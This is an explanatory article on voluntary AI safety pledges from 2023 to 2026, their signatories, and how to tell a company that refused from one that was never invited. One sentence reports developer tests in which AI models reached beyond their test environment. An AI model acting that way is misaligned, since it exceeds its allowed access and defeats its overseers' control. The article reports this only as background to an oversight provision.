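# Who Was Invited to Sign Voluntary AI Safety Pledges, and Who Refused

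## The pledges and the governments behind them

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a public promise by companies, not required by law, to follow stated safety practices. Governments have gathered several such pledges from AI developers since 2023. The White House announced one with seven companies in July 2023. The British and South Korean governments announced another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and President Donald Trump signed a third with executives of six firms on 29 September 2026. Some well-known developers are missing from each list. In public debate, people usually call them "holdouts", whether or not anyone asked them to sign.

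### Pledges, conveners and frontier models

Some governments regulate AI developers by statute. The European Union's AI Act binds any developer that falls within its terms, whereas a pledge covers only the companies that agree to it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) see advantages in voluntary commitments. Companies can try different ways of keeping a promise, pursue goals other than limiting their legal risk, and follow one set of practices across countries whose laws differ. But nobody penalises a company for breaking its word. A company may decline to take part, or it may sign and then change nothing, keep only some of its promises, or act in ways that outsiders cannot check.

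The convener is the government or other body that decides whom to ask and announces the result, so it controls much of what the public can know about a list. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) listed the sixteen companies that had agreed at Seoul but not how many had been approached. The White House omitted the same figure when it announced a second group of signatories in September 2023. Conveners also choose how to describe the companies. The British release called its sixteen "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", and a reader who believes that will assume a missing company was either unimportant or unwilling.

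All three pledges concern frontier models, which are roughly general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best ones already in use. Which models qualify changes with every major release, and *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) calls the term a moving label. Lawmakers have tried to fix the definition by setting thresholds for the computation used in training. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps). California and New York set theirs ten times as high, at 10²⁶.

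The conveners of 2023 and 2024 compared models with one another instead, and their wording affected which companies had anything to do. In AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set a stricter test. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Those promises therefore did not cover existing models or new ones that only matched GPT-4.

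When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the standard of comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model. Even a firm well behind the leaders then had obligations each time it surpassed its own best model. The change did not help with every newcomer, though. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely do not develop models, which makes a promise to guard model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) an odd thing to ask of them.

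The Frontier Model Forum, which is easy to confuse with these pledges, is a non-profit that AI companies set up in 2023 and fund through membership fees. No government runs it. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it identifies best practices, supports safety research, helps companies and governments share information about risks, and does no lobbying. For membership purposes, it defines a "frontier" model as any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide deployment for at least twelve months. This definition is meant to admit more firms than the handful at the very top.

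Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge their risks, have review processes that could delay or stop a release, and commit money for at least three years. In mid-2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta had joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. All six had signed the White House commitments, which included establishing or joining such a forum. IBM, Cohere and Inflection AI had by then signed both the White House and Seoul pledges but were not members, so a company's absence from the Forum does not mean it has made no promises to a government.

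### Three pledges

The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) dates the first announcement to 21 July 2023, two months after President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the heads of four of the seven companies. The seven made eight promises. They would have insiders and independent experts attack their models to find dangerous flaws (red-teaming), including biological, chemical and cyber risks. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also promised to develop ways for users to tell when audio or images are AI-generated, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change. Eight more firms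 signed on 12 September 2023. Apple signed last, on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The companies said they intended the promises to hold until regulation on the same issues came into force.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted together six months after the first summit at Bletchley Park in England. The sixteen original signatories were companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. They reaffirmed practices that match the eight White House promises almost item for item, and made the more demanding promise to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In a safety framework, a developer explains how it measures severe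 risks, at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable, and what it will do as a model gets close. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the companies promised not to develop or deploy the model. They set the thresholds themselves, taking input from their home governments "as appropriate", and could withhold commercially sensitive details. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai had joined on 7 February 2025, which brought the total to twenty. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation non-profit METR counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind in December 2025. All twelve were Seoul signatories, so by METR's count eight of the twenty signatories still had no published policy well past the deadline.

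The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is named for the term Trump now prefers for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks on companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not break into technical systems. An internal team then checks that those controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems they identify. The provision on break-ins followed recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment.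 *US AI accord* (Business Standard) notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method; the signatories are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

| Pledge | Date | Convener | Signatories | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023; further signatories on 12 September 2023 and 26 July 2024 | White House (Biden) | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. July 2024: Apple | Eight practices, among them red-teaming, information sharing, security for model weights, marking of AI-generated content and public reporting |
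| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024; further signatories on 7 February 2025 | UK and South Korean governments | May 2024: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere (North America); Mistral AI (Europe); G42, Technology Innovation Institute (Middle East); Naver, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai (Asia). February 2025: 01.ai, Magic AI, MiniMax, Nvidia | A published safety framework with risk thresholds; no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below them |
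| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | White House (Trump) | At signing: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee |

### No duty to join

No law required any of these companies to sign, and signing brought little enforcement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, said in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that officials had not explained how anyone would hold the seven firms to their word. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that no one had set up a mechanism to monitor them. At Seoul the main check was publicity, since outsiders can judge a company against the thresholds it publishes. Trump called his accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times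 reports in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* that it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

Biden's officials called the 2023 promises a bridge to government action and said that new laws would have to follow. When the Seoul list came out, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed it and said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Even the 2026 signatories agreed that it might in time make sense to turn the steps into law, according to the text quoted in the IANS report *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump, meanwhile, has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

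Readers can consult three lists to see which developers have accepted limits on their conduct, but the lists differ. Counting later additions, 26 companies appear on at least one, and only Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI appear on all three. Apple joined the first list a year after it began. Microsoft signed in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2026, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was at the White House meeting where the others signed. Mistral AI, a French company, is only on the Seoul list. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable model had sent Nvidia's share price down, is on none. The lists name only companies that agreed to sign, so a developer's absence does not by itself show that it refused.

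## Six ways a developer can be missing from a list

Calling a missing developer a holdout implies that it held out, and that takes four premises. For a developer X and a given pledge, they are:

1. X is not on the list.
2. X could have signed.
3. X knew that it could.
4. X decided against it.

Anyone can check whether X is on the list by reading it. The other three premises, that X could have signed, knew this and decided against it, depend on communications between the company and the convener, which are usually private. If all four premises hold, X is a refuser. In each of the five other ways a developer can be missing, at least one premise is false or unproven.

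| Kind of absence | Not on the list | Could have signed | Knew that it could | Decided against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never invited to join a curated list | True | False | False | False; it had no offer to decline |
| Ineligible, or not yet in existence | True | False | False | False |
| Invited and refused | True | True | True | True |
| Invited, and still negotiating or silent | True | True | True, if the invitation reached someone able to decide | Unproven |
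| Aware of an open offer but not joining | True | True | True | Unproven; it may never have considered the offer |
| Signed later, or in part | False from the date it signed | True on that date, unknown before | True on that date, unknown before | False, except for any promises it declined |

On a curated list, the convener invites each member individually, so a company that isn't invited can't sign. Under open accession, any eligible developer may sign without an invitation. A company that was never invited to join a curated list has not refused to sign, even if it knew about the pledge and disliked it.

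### What would establish each kind

The best evidence that a convener never invited a developer is the convener's own record of whom it approached, provided the record is complete. A company can say that nobody asked it, but a company that quietly refused might say the same. Guest lists are a poor substitute because a company missing from one may still sign. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names the four firms whose chief executives Biden and Harris called together that May: Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was not among them, yet it signed in July.

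Showing that a developer was ineligible requires an entry rule and some facts about the company on the day of signing. Sometimes a date is enough, since a firm founded in 2025 cannot have refused a pledge in 2023. More often, the rule is hard to find. The White House had a test for which models its pledge covered, but that test did not determine who could sign, since the signatories included the firms that Wang and colleagues describe as largely not developing models. The White House called its September signatories "leading AI companies", a phrase that outsiders cannot use to test whether a company was eligible. The Frontier Model Forum publishes its membership criteria, so outsiders can at least judge who might have applied.

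Survey researchers have long faced a similar problem, because many of the businesses they want to study never answer. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025) has separate codes for businesses that refused, businesses that researchers could not reach, businesses they never tried to contact and businesses whose eligibility they could not determine. It classes businesses that have closed, left the country or changed industry as "not eligible", and it has a code for duplicates, where one listing is part of another. The same distinctions matter for pledges, since a laboratory may be missing under its own name only because its parent signed.

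The strongest evidence of a refusal is a dated statement in which the company names the pledge and declines to sign it, as Meta did in 2025 with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A convener's statement that the company declined an invitation is nearly as good, though a convener whose negotiations failed may want to blame the other side. News reports are weaker, especially those without named sources. Who refused also matters. AAPOR codes a refusal by a gatekeeper separately from a refusal by the person who has the data, and a lobbyist's cool reply to an official is closer to a gatekeeper's refusal.

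Under AAPOR's rules, researchers give a business the final code "refusal" if it refuses at first contact and they never reach it again. By the same reasoning, a developer that says no in May and ignores letters in June has refused.

An invited developer that has not answered is harder to classify. A dated invitation with no reply would establish its status, as would a company statement that it is still considering the text. AAPOR counts a case as non-contact if a known contact is never available, but as an implicit refusal if the person breaks an appointment or sends back a blank form. The status of several companies at the White House lunch of 29 September 2026 is unclear. Hindustan Times named Microsoft's Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's chief executive Lisa Su among those who attended and did not sign, but gave no reason for any of them.

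*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports from two news outlets that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a draft before that lunch. Semafor relied on one source and had confirmation from two more, and Politico cited five people. Agreement among several unnamed sources is decent evidence that a draft was circulated, but to show that a particular guest refused, a reporter would also need a source for that company's answer.

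Where an offer is open, the published terms of accession show that the developer could have signed. A reply to a journalist, or any public comment on the pledge, can show that it knew about the offer. A company that tells a reporter it has no plans to sign has decided, at least for now, and can fairly be called a refuser. A company that has said nothing may have rejected the offer or may never have considered it, and "did not join" is accurate either way.

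Dated lists are the obvious evidence for late signatories, the companies that join after the first announcement. The UK government's page for the Seoul commitments has a dated log of updates, including the one that added the February 2025 signatories. The log shows when a company's name appeared, but not whether the company was uninvited, undecided or opposed before then. Apple signed the White House commitments a year after the first seven companies, and could have been in any of those positions during that year. Signing late is different from signing another pledge, as xAI did when it joined at Seoul in 2024 after never appearing on the 2023 White House list. AAPOR advises researchers to update a case's status without overwriting earlier entries, and anyone tracking pledges would benefit from doing the same.

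A partial signatory accepts some parts of a pledge and declines others, as xAI did in 2025 when it signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU code. Identifying one requires the text of what the company accepted. Survey researchers use a similar category, which AAPOR wants them to define in advance. In AAPOR's scheme, a business that supplies at least half of the required items, but not all, is a "partial complete", and one that supplies fewer is a "minimal complete". Counting items works less well for pledges, because the one promise a company declines may be the only demanding one.

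Careless sorting distorts some counts more than others. AAPOR cites studies in which inconsistent coding rules changed response rates only slightly, but it warns that they can affect refusal and non-contact rates more. Similarly, the signatories to a pledge are hard to miscount, but the number of "holdouts" depends on which developers are included.

### Invitation, then acceptance

A company appears on a curated list only if the convener invites it and the company then accepts. The chance that a developer appears is therefore the chance that it is invited multiplied by the chance that it accepts if invited. An outsider who sees only the list sees the combined result and cannot work out either chance separately.

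Labour economists faced this problem when studying trade unions. *The Determination of the Union Status of Workers* (Farber, 1982) argued that a worker ends up in a union job only if he wants one and a union employer hires him. A worker in a non-union job may not have wanted a union job, or may have wanted one but not been hired. Earlier studies had mostly treated union status as the worker's choice alone. *Job Queues and the Union Status of Workers* (Abowd and Farber, 1982) tested that simpler model against one with queues for union jobs and rejected the simpler one. It concluded that most people entering the labour market preferred union jobs but could not get them.

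To find out what the non-members wanted, Farber used a 1977 American survey that had asked non-union workers how they would vote in a secret ballot on union representation in their current job. Of the 915 workers in his sample, 337 had union jobs and 578 did not. Among those 578, 37% (about 214 people) said they would vote for a union. A researcher who assumed every non-member had turned unions down would have been wrong about more than a third of them.

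That extra question also let Farber separate causes that membership figures alone can't distinguish. Southern workers were less likely to be in unions partly because they wanted them somewhat less and partly because union jobs were scarcer relative to demand. Similarly, a pledge may have few signatories from some country because developers there were reluctant, because the convener asked few of them, or for both reasons.

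As Farber discussed, the method is limited because the survey measured what workers wanted in 1977, whereas their union status depended on what they and their employers had wanted when they were hired. A journalist who asks a company today whether it would have signed in 2023 has the same problem, and the company can give an agreeable answer without consequence.

Counting every developer missing from a list as a refuser can greatly overstate the refusal rate. Suppose a convener invites 8 of 20 developers, and 7 sign and one refuses. The published list omits 13 developers, so an observer who counts them all as refusers gets a refusal rate of 65% (13 of 20). The rate among invited developers is 12.5% (1 of 8). The other 12 missing developers were never invited, so the label "holdout" is wrong for them.

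The chance of being invited was 8/20, or 40%, and the chance of accepting an invitation was 7/8, or 87.5%. Their product is 7/20, or 35%. The result would also be 35% if the convener had invited all 20 developers and 7 had accepted, or had invited only 7 and all had accepted.

Now take away the invitation list and leave only the seven published names. Any number of the absentees from 0 to 13 could have refused, and each possibility implies a different refusal rate. (The figures assume that every invited company has given an answer.)

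| Refusers among the 13 absentees | Developers invited | Refusal rate among those invited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0% |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% |
| 7 | 14 | 50% |
| 13 | 20 | 65% |

Other evidence can narrow the range. If one absentee announces that it refused, the minimum number of refusals rises to 1. If three others show convincingly that nobody approached them, the maximum falls to 10. The refusal rate is then between 12.5% and about 59%, which is still too wide to support much of a claim about the industry.

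Survey researchers face a similar gap when a business doesn't respond and they cannot tell whether it was eligible for the survey. Some of their formulas use an estimate, called *e*, of the share of such cases that were eligible. AAPOR's *Estimating the Eligibility Status of Cases with Unknown Eligibility* (2025) cautions that there are many ways to estimate *e* and that the choice may change the final rates significantly. Outsiders looking at a pledge lack even the log of calls and letters that a survey office can work from, so any figure they chose for the share of absent developers that were invited would be a guess.

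Conveners also have a reason to keep refusals rare, since a company that publicly turns down a government spoils the announcement. If the convener in the example asks only the 7 firms it is sure will sign, and all 7 do, officials can truthfully report that every company they approached agreed. That report gives no information about the other 13, some of which might have signed if asked.

An invitation record can also hide refusals. Officials may call companies informally first and send formal invitations only to those that seem willing. If they called all 20 and 13 said no, the record would again show 7 invitations and 7 acceptances. So a record shows whether a missing company refused or was never asked only if it includes informal approaches.

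Even a perfect record covers only the choices that companies actually faced. In the original example, the convener never asked 12 of the 20 developers. If it had, anywhere from none to all 12 might have signed, for a total of 7 to 19 signatories. The observer's 65% would be the correct refusal rate only if all 12 had refused. The 12 might not have behaved like the 8 that were invited, because the convener may have picked those 8 for being likely to agree.

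### When others are "welcome"

Conveners sometimes announce a curated list and add that other companies may join. On 20 July 2023, the day before the first White House announcement, an official told reporters that others "may choose — and we welcome them choosing — joining these commitments", as quoted in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). The official also expected other companies to see that they were obliged to meet the same standards. If that was an offer to everyone, any AI developer that followed the news and didn't join could appear to have refused.

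This view has some merit. A large developer follows the news, employs people who deal with Washington, and could have called the White House. The list was still open, since eight more companies signed within eight weeks. A company that wanted to sign but only waited for an invitation may not have been very eager.

Economists use the term "unraveling" for the process by which silence comes to reveal bad information, an argument Grossman and Milgrom set out in 1981. Suppose every restaurant in a town has a hygiene grade, diners know this, and posting the grade is free. Restaurants with an A post it. Diners then assume that a restaurant with no posted grade has a B at best, so restaurants with a B post theirs to avoid being taken for something worse, and those with a C follow for the same reason. In the end, only the restaurants with the worst grade don't post it, and diners can infer what it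 is.

The unraveling argument depends on conditions that a general invitation to sign does not meet. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) notes that unraveling can stay incomplete if disclosure is costly or if observers do not know whether the silent party has anything to disclose. Signing a pledge is costly for a company that means to keep it, since it may have to pay for outside testing or publish a safety framework. Observers also cannot tell which companies had a real chance to sign. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) adds that the silent party cannot prove it has nothing to show, and likewise a company that was never invited has no document to prove it. A careless company can also sign a pledge, whereas a hygiene grade of A has to be earned.

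The 2023 welcome also seems not to have been an open offer. An unnamed official made the remark to journalists without giving entry criteria, a deadline or a procedure for signing. On the same call, officials would not confirm whether any company beyond the seven would join. In September the administration wrote that it had "secured" the eight new commitments and had called the companies' leaders to the White House. That sounds more like officials recruiting than companies applying, though it could also describe a company that approached the administration first.

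The welcome also had no limit of size or country, so treating it as an invitation would make every AI company in the world that stayed off the list a refuser, including start-ups that had never dealt with any government. These companies fit better under "not attempted", AAPOR's category for businesses that researchers never tried to contact. An advertisement inviting all businesses to take part would not make refusers of those that ignored it.

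So silence after a general welcome shows at most that a company did not join. It is stronger evidence that the company chose not to join if the convener publishes terms, and stronger still if the convener accepts a company it had not approached, because that shows the offer was real. Time also strengthens the evidence, since a large developer that has stayed off an open list for two years has probably thought about joining. In 2026 Zuckerberg described the White House accord as something "the whole industry could come to", but he was speaking as a signatory, and whether others can join depends on the White House and the other signatories. A reporter can learn more by asking a missing company whether anyone offered it the text, and what it answered.

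## How the White House chose its first seven firms, and those that followed

When the White House announced its 2023 signatories, it did not say how it had chosen them or which companies officials had approached. Officials did explain one decision from spring 2023, to leave Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, out of a meeting. Outsiders have to infer the rest from guest lists, press calls, the wording of the commitments and what the signing companies said afterwards.

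### Four chief executives in May

Officials were talking to AI companies before that meeting. In April 2023 Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from several technology companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, she urged them to consider watermarking, or marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. Doing this for audio and images was one of the eight promises made by the companies that signed in July.

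On 4 May Vice President Harris and nine other senior officials met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google (White House readout, 2023). President Biden dropped in. The White House's fact sheet for the day, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), described their firms as American companies "at the forefront of AI innovation".

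An official had used the same phrase on a call with reporters the evening before. In the transcript, the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), eleven reporters asked questions on subjects from European regulation to copyright. None asked how the White House had picked the four, and the official did not explain. An official did say that the administration was in "constant contact" with many companies working on AI. The four were therefore chosen from a larger group that officials already knew.

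The White House explained its choice of guests only afterwards, and only because Mark Zuckerberg was conspicuously missing. Mollman (2023), in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited to its A.I*, an article for Fortune, reports that an official told CNN the meeting was for firms "currently leading in the space", above all those with consumer products. Meta had spent a decade on AI research, but its chief technology officer had just said that it would commercialise its generative AI by December. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google already had public chatbots. The official's reason therefore fits Meta's omission reasonably well, but it fits Anthropic's inclusion less well, since few consumers had heard of the company.

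The official was explaining who was invited, and neither the readout nor the fact sheet mentions a pledge for the four companies to sign. Zuckerberg's absence in May is good evidence that officials did not then count Meta among the leaders, but it doesn't indicate whether Meta would have signed anything.

On the same day, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI had agreed to let thousands of people test their models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, on a platform built by Scale AI. Meta was not among them either. Nvidia, Stability AI and Scale AI signed the voluntary commitments that September, but Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, never did.

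### Seven companies in July

All four companies from the May meeting signed on 21 July, along with Meta, Amazon and Inflection AI, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. According to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*, Amodei and Inflection's Mustafa Suleyman were the only guests that day who ran a whole company. Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI sent presidents, and Amazon sent the head of its cloud business. Zuckerberg was absent again, although Meta was included this time.

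The companies' remarks suggest that the administration took the initiative. Meta's Nick Clegg welcomed a "White House-led process", and NVIDIA later announced its support for commitments "that the Biden Administration developed". Companies influenced the agenda at least once, when they asked after the May meeting for another on cybersecurity threats and the White House held it. No official account describes when the text of the commitments first reached Meta, Amazon or Inflection, or who else saw it.

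The administration named twenty foreign governments it had consulted while developing the commitments, including Australia and the United Kingdom. It did not publish a similar list of companies, which would have settled most of the questions about who was left out and who declined.

An outsider can only propose a rule and check it against the seven names. The rule that the official gave in May does not fit the July list. Amazon was not known for a consumer chatbot, and Meta's big release that week was Llama 2, a model that developers could download and modify. The release probably came too late to explain Meta's invitation, since the announcement followed within days. TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Is Coming for Sam Altman and OpenAI* describes Meta as having rapidly shipped competing products since the May meeting. Those products may have changed officials' minds, but the article was about corporate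 rivalry and did not report how the White House chose the firms.

Size does not explain the choice either. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, divided the seven into four established technology giants and three AI labs. Inflection was by far the least familiar of the labs. The legal blogger Ralph Losey put its value at $4 billion, far below that of Apple, Nvidia or IBM, none of which signed in July.

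Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offered a more promising rule. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), he wrote that the seven included most of the organisations with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems. This would explain the inclusion of Meta and of Inflection, which had just raised $1.3 billion and claimed to have the best AI hardware in the world. It would also explain the absence of large companies that mostly used AI or sold parts for it. But Fist was judging the finished list from outside. He also wrote "most", so there may have been a capable developer that the White House did not ask or did not persuade.

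The text of the commitments partly supports him. Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry's current best, so the obvious companies to ask were those that might build one. The White House gave five examples of current models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image generator DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. But it named no models from the other three signatories, Meta, Microsoft and Inflection.

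The examples did not include every strong model, and Microsoft's absence is easy to explain because its best-known AI products ran on OpenAI's models. Still, a company evidently did not need one of the named models to be chosen. If the White House chose firms by capability, it did so loosely, counting what a company might soon build as well as what it had built.

Fist also pointed out a practical limit on how many companies the White House could include. The July wording excluded narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and he thought getting commitments from all the relevant makers of those would be "near impossible" because there were so many. Officials who wanted an announcement within a few months had good reason to keep the group small. They may also have preferred American companies. All seven were American, and the May fact sheet had stressed that the first four were American. The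 White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told NPR that US companies led the world in innovation.

Officials most likely began with the four companies they had met in May and added three that had the money and hardware to train very large models. This is an inference from the names and the text. The White House could also have asked ten or fifteen companies and published only the seven that agreed.

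### Eight more companies and a new threshold

The day before the July announcement, an official said that other companies were welcome to join. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, hoped for "broad adoption by industry". Losey (2023), in *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI*, predicted that others would sign later, if only to claim that their technology now matched that of the first seven.

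Eight more firms signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Zients and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, met their representatives at the White House, FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks* reported. The administration called the new signatures a "second round" and again gave no criteria for choosing the firms.

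The second group would not pass Fist's test. Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir were mainly software companies, Nvidia sold chips, and Scale AI prepared data and ran evaluations for other developers. The group also included the first non-American firms, Cohere from Canada and Stability AI from Britain. The eight companies look more like a cross-section of the businesses supplying and using generative AI than the next eight contenders to build the strongest model.

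How they came to sign is mostly undocumented. Palantir praised the administration in its statement for making the issue a priority but did not say who had approached whom. Nvidia had other business in Washington that week. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, testified to a Senate subcommittee on the day it signed, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due at a closed Senate meeting on AI the next day. Nvidia, Stability AI and Scale AI had already worked with the White House on the DEF CON exercise, so either side would have known whom to contact about signing.

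The new signatories accepted a different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), published in September. It makes few changes to the July version, but those changes closely suit the newcomers.

| Part of the text | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI | Generative AI "foundation" models, the large general models on which developers build products |
| Threshold for promises about particular models | More powerful than the industry's current best | More powerful than the signing company's own current best |
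| Companies' roles | No mention | Different companies have different responsibilities, depending on their role in developing AI |
| Risks to examine in red-teaming | All the listed risks | The listed risks, where relevant to the model's capabilities and use |
| Privacy law and contracts | No mention as limits on testing or information sharing | Companies test and share information in a manner consistent with both |

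Most of these changes would matter to a company that sells software to other businesses. Such a company holds customers' data under contract and may adapt models that someone else trained. It would want to be sure it could keep the promises without breaking its contracts or having to test a customer-service tool for its usefulness in building weapons. The eight companies, or officials anticipating their objections, may have asked for the changes, but this is a guess because the White House did not publish its reasons.

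The most consequential change was to the threshold for which models were covered. Suppose GPT-4 scores 100 on some measure of overall power, and a company whose best model scores 60 releases one that scores 75. The July wording does not cover the new model, because GPT-4 is still stronger. The September wording does, because the model is stronger than anything the company has made. For OpenAI, which had the strongest model at the time, the two wordings covered the same models.

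The July wording already allowed companies behind the frontier to sign, and Meta and Inflection did so without having a model among the White House's examples. The threshold affected what a company committed to by signing. Five of the eight promises, on red-teaming, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, marking AI-generated content and publishing reports on capabilities, were limited to models or systems "within scope". The other three, on sharing information, studying societal risks and using AI for social problems, applied regardless. A company that never surpassed the industry's best would have had no specific commitments under the five limited promises. The September wording gave the newcomers some, which also made their signatures more worth announcing.

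An official described the new scope more broadly than the text does. An excerpt of press coverage reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation paraphrases the official as saying the commitments would apply to the next system each company released. The text covers the next model that is more powerful than the company's previous best. In the example above, a cheaper model scoring 55 would count under the official's description but not under the text. Companies often release smaller models after large ones, so the difference could matter.

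Neither the September text nor the accompanying announcement states whether the first seven companies had accepted the new threshold. The two groups are different kinds of company, and they may also have promised different things.

### xAI, a few weeks old

Elon Musk's company xAI is the easier to explain of the two best-known absences from July 2023. The Washington Times (2023) reported on the day of the White House ceremony that Musk had launched it that same month, so it was at most three weeks old and had no record as a developer. Officials may have considered xAI and decided against it, but its age is enough to explain why it was missing.

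The White House was willing to include start-ups. Inflection was only about a year old, but by July it had a public chatbot and more than a billion dollars in new funding. A company that had just announced its existence would have failed both the official's test of "currently leading in the space" and Fist's test of having the means to build at the frontier.

There is some circumstantial evidence for a snub. In August 2021 the Biden White House held an event on electric vehicles without Musk, although his company Tesla led the field. As Mollman recounts, Musk wrote that it "seems odd that Tesla wasn't invited". Jen Psaki, then the press secretary, replied that the companies standing with Biden were the three largest employers of United Auto Workers members. Musk has discouraged unions at Tesla. So the administration had once passed over his company for reasons that had little to do with its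 technology. But this would be more persuasive evidence of a snub in July 2023 if xAI had been a serious developer by then.

xAI's youth becomes a weaker explanation for its absence over time. The company was still very young when the second group signed in September 2023. By May 2024 it had signed the Seoul commitments, so it was old enough to join a government pledge and willing to join at least one. Two months later the White House added Apple but not xAI. Perhaps officials still did not want Musk's company, Musk did not want to sign a Biden pledge, or neither side raised it. Without a statement from either side that settles the question, xAI's status from 2024 onwards should be recorded as unknown.

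### Apple, a year late

Commentators noticed Apple's absence at once. Android Authority's *Google, Microsoft, and more commit to AI safety at White House* (2023) called the company "noticeably absent". AppleInsider's *AI companies pledge to safety commitments at White House* (2023) said the reason was unclear but suggested that the absence raised questions about Apple's stance on AI safety. The absence would raise those questions only if Apple had turned the White House down.

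Losey was more careful, writing that Apple apparently had not been invited, "or maybe they were, and decided not to attend". But he called Amazon's absence from the Frontier Model Forum "recalcitrance", though he had no more evidence of a refusal there than he had for Apple. Four of the seven firms had founded the Forum, an industry body, a few days after the White House ceremony, and Amazon joined the following May.

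The reason to think nobody invited Apple is that in July 2023 it had released no generative AI product to rival those of the signatories. It used machine learning throughout its devices, for instance to correct typing, but the commitments were aimed at generative models more powerful than GPT-4. An official looking for companies "currently leading in the space" would have had little reason to invite it. Apple was also missing from the broader September group, which suggests that its lack of a product mattered more than the small size of the first list.

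Apple, however, had the means to take part. The Verge had reported two days before the announcement that Apple was testing a chatbot, so the pledges were relevant to its plans. After eight more firms joined in September, Apple would also have known that the White House was still accepting signatures. This suggests that Apple was in no hurry to sign, but not that it had refused.

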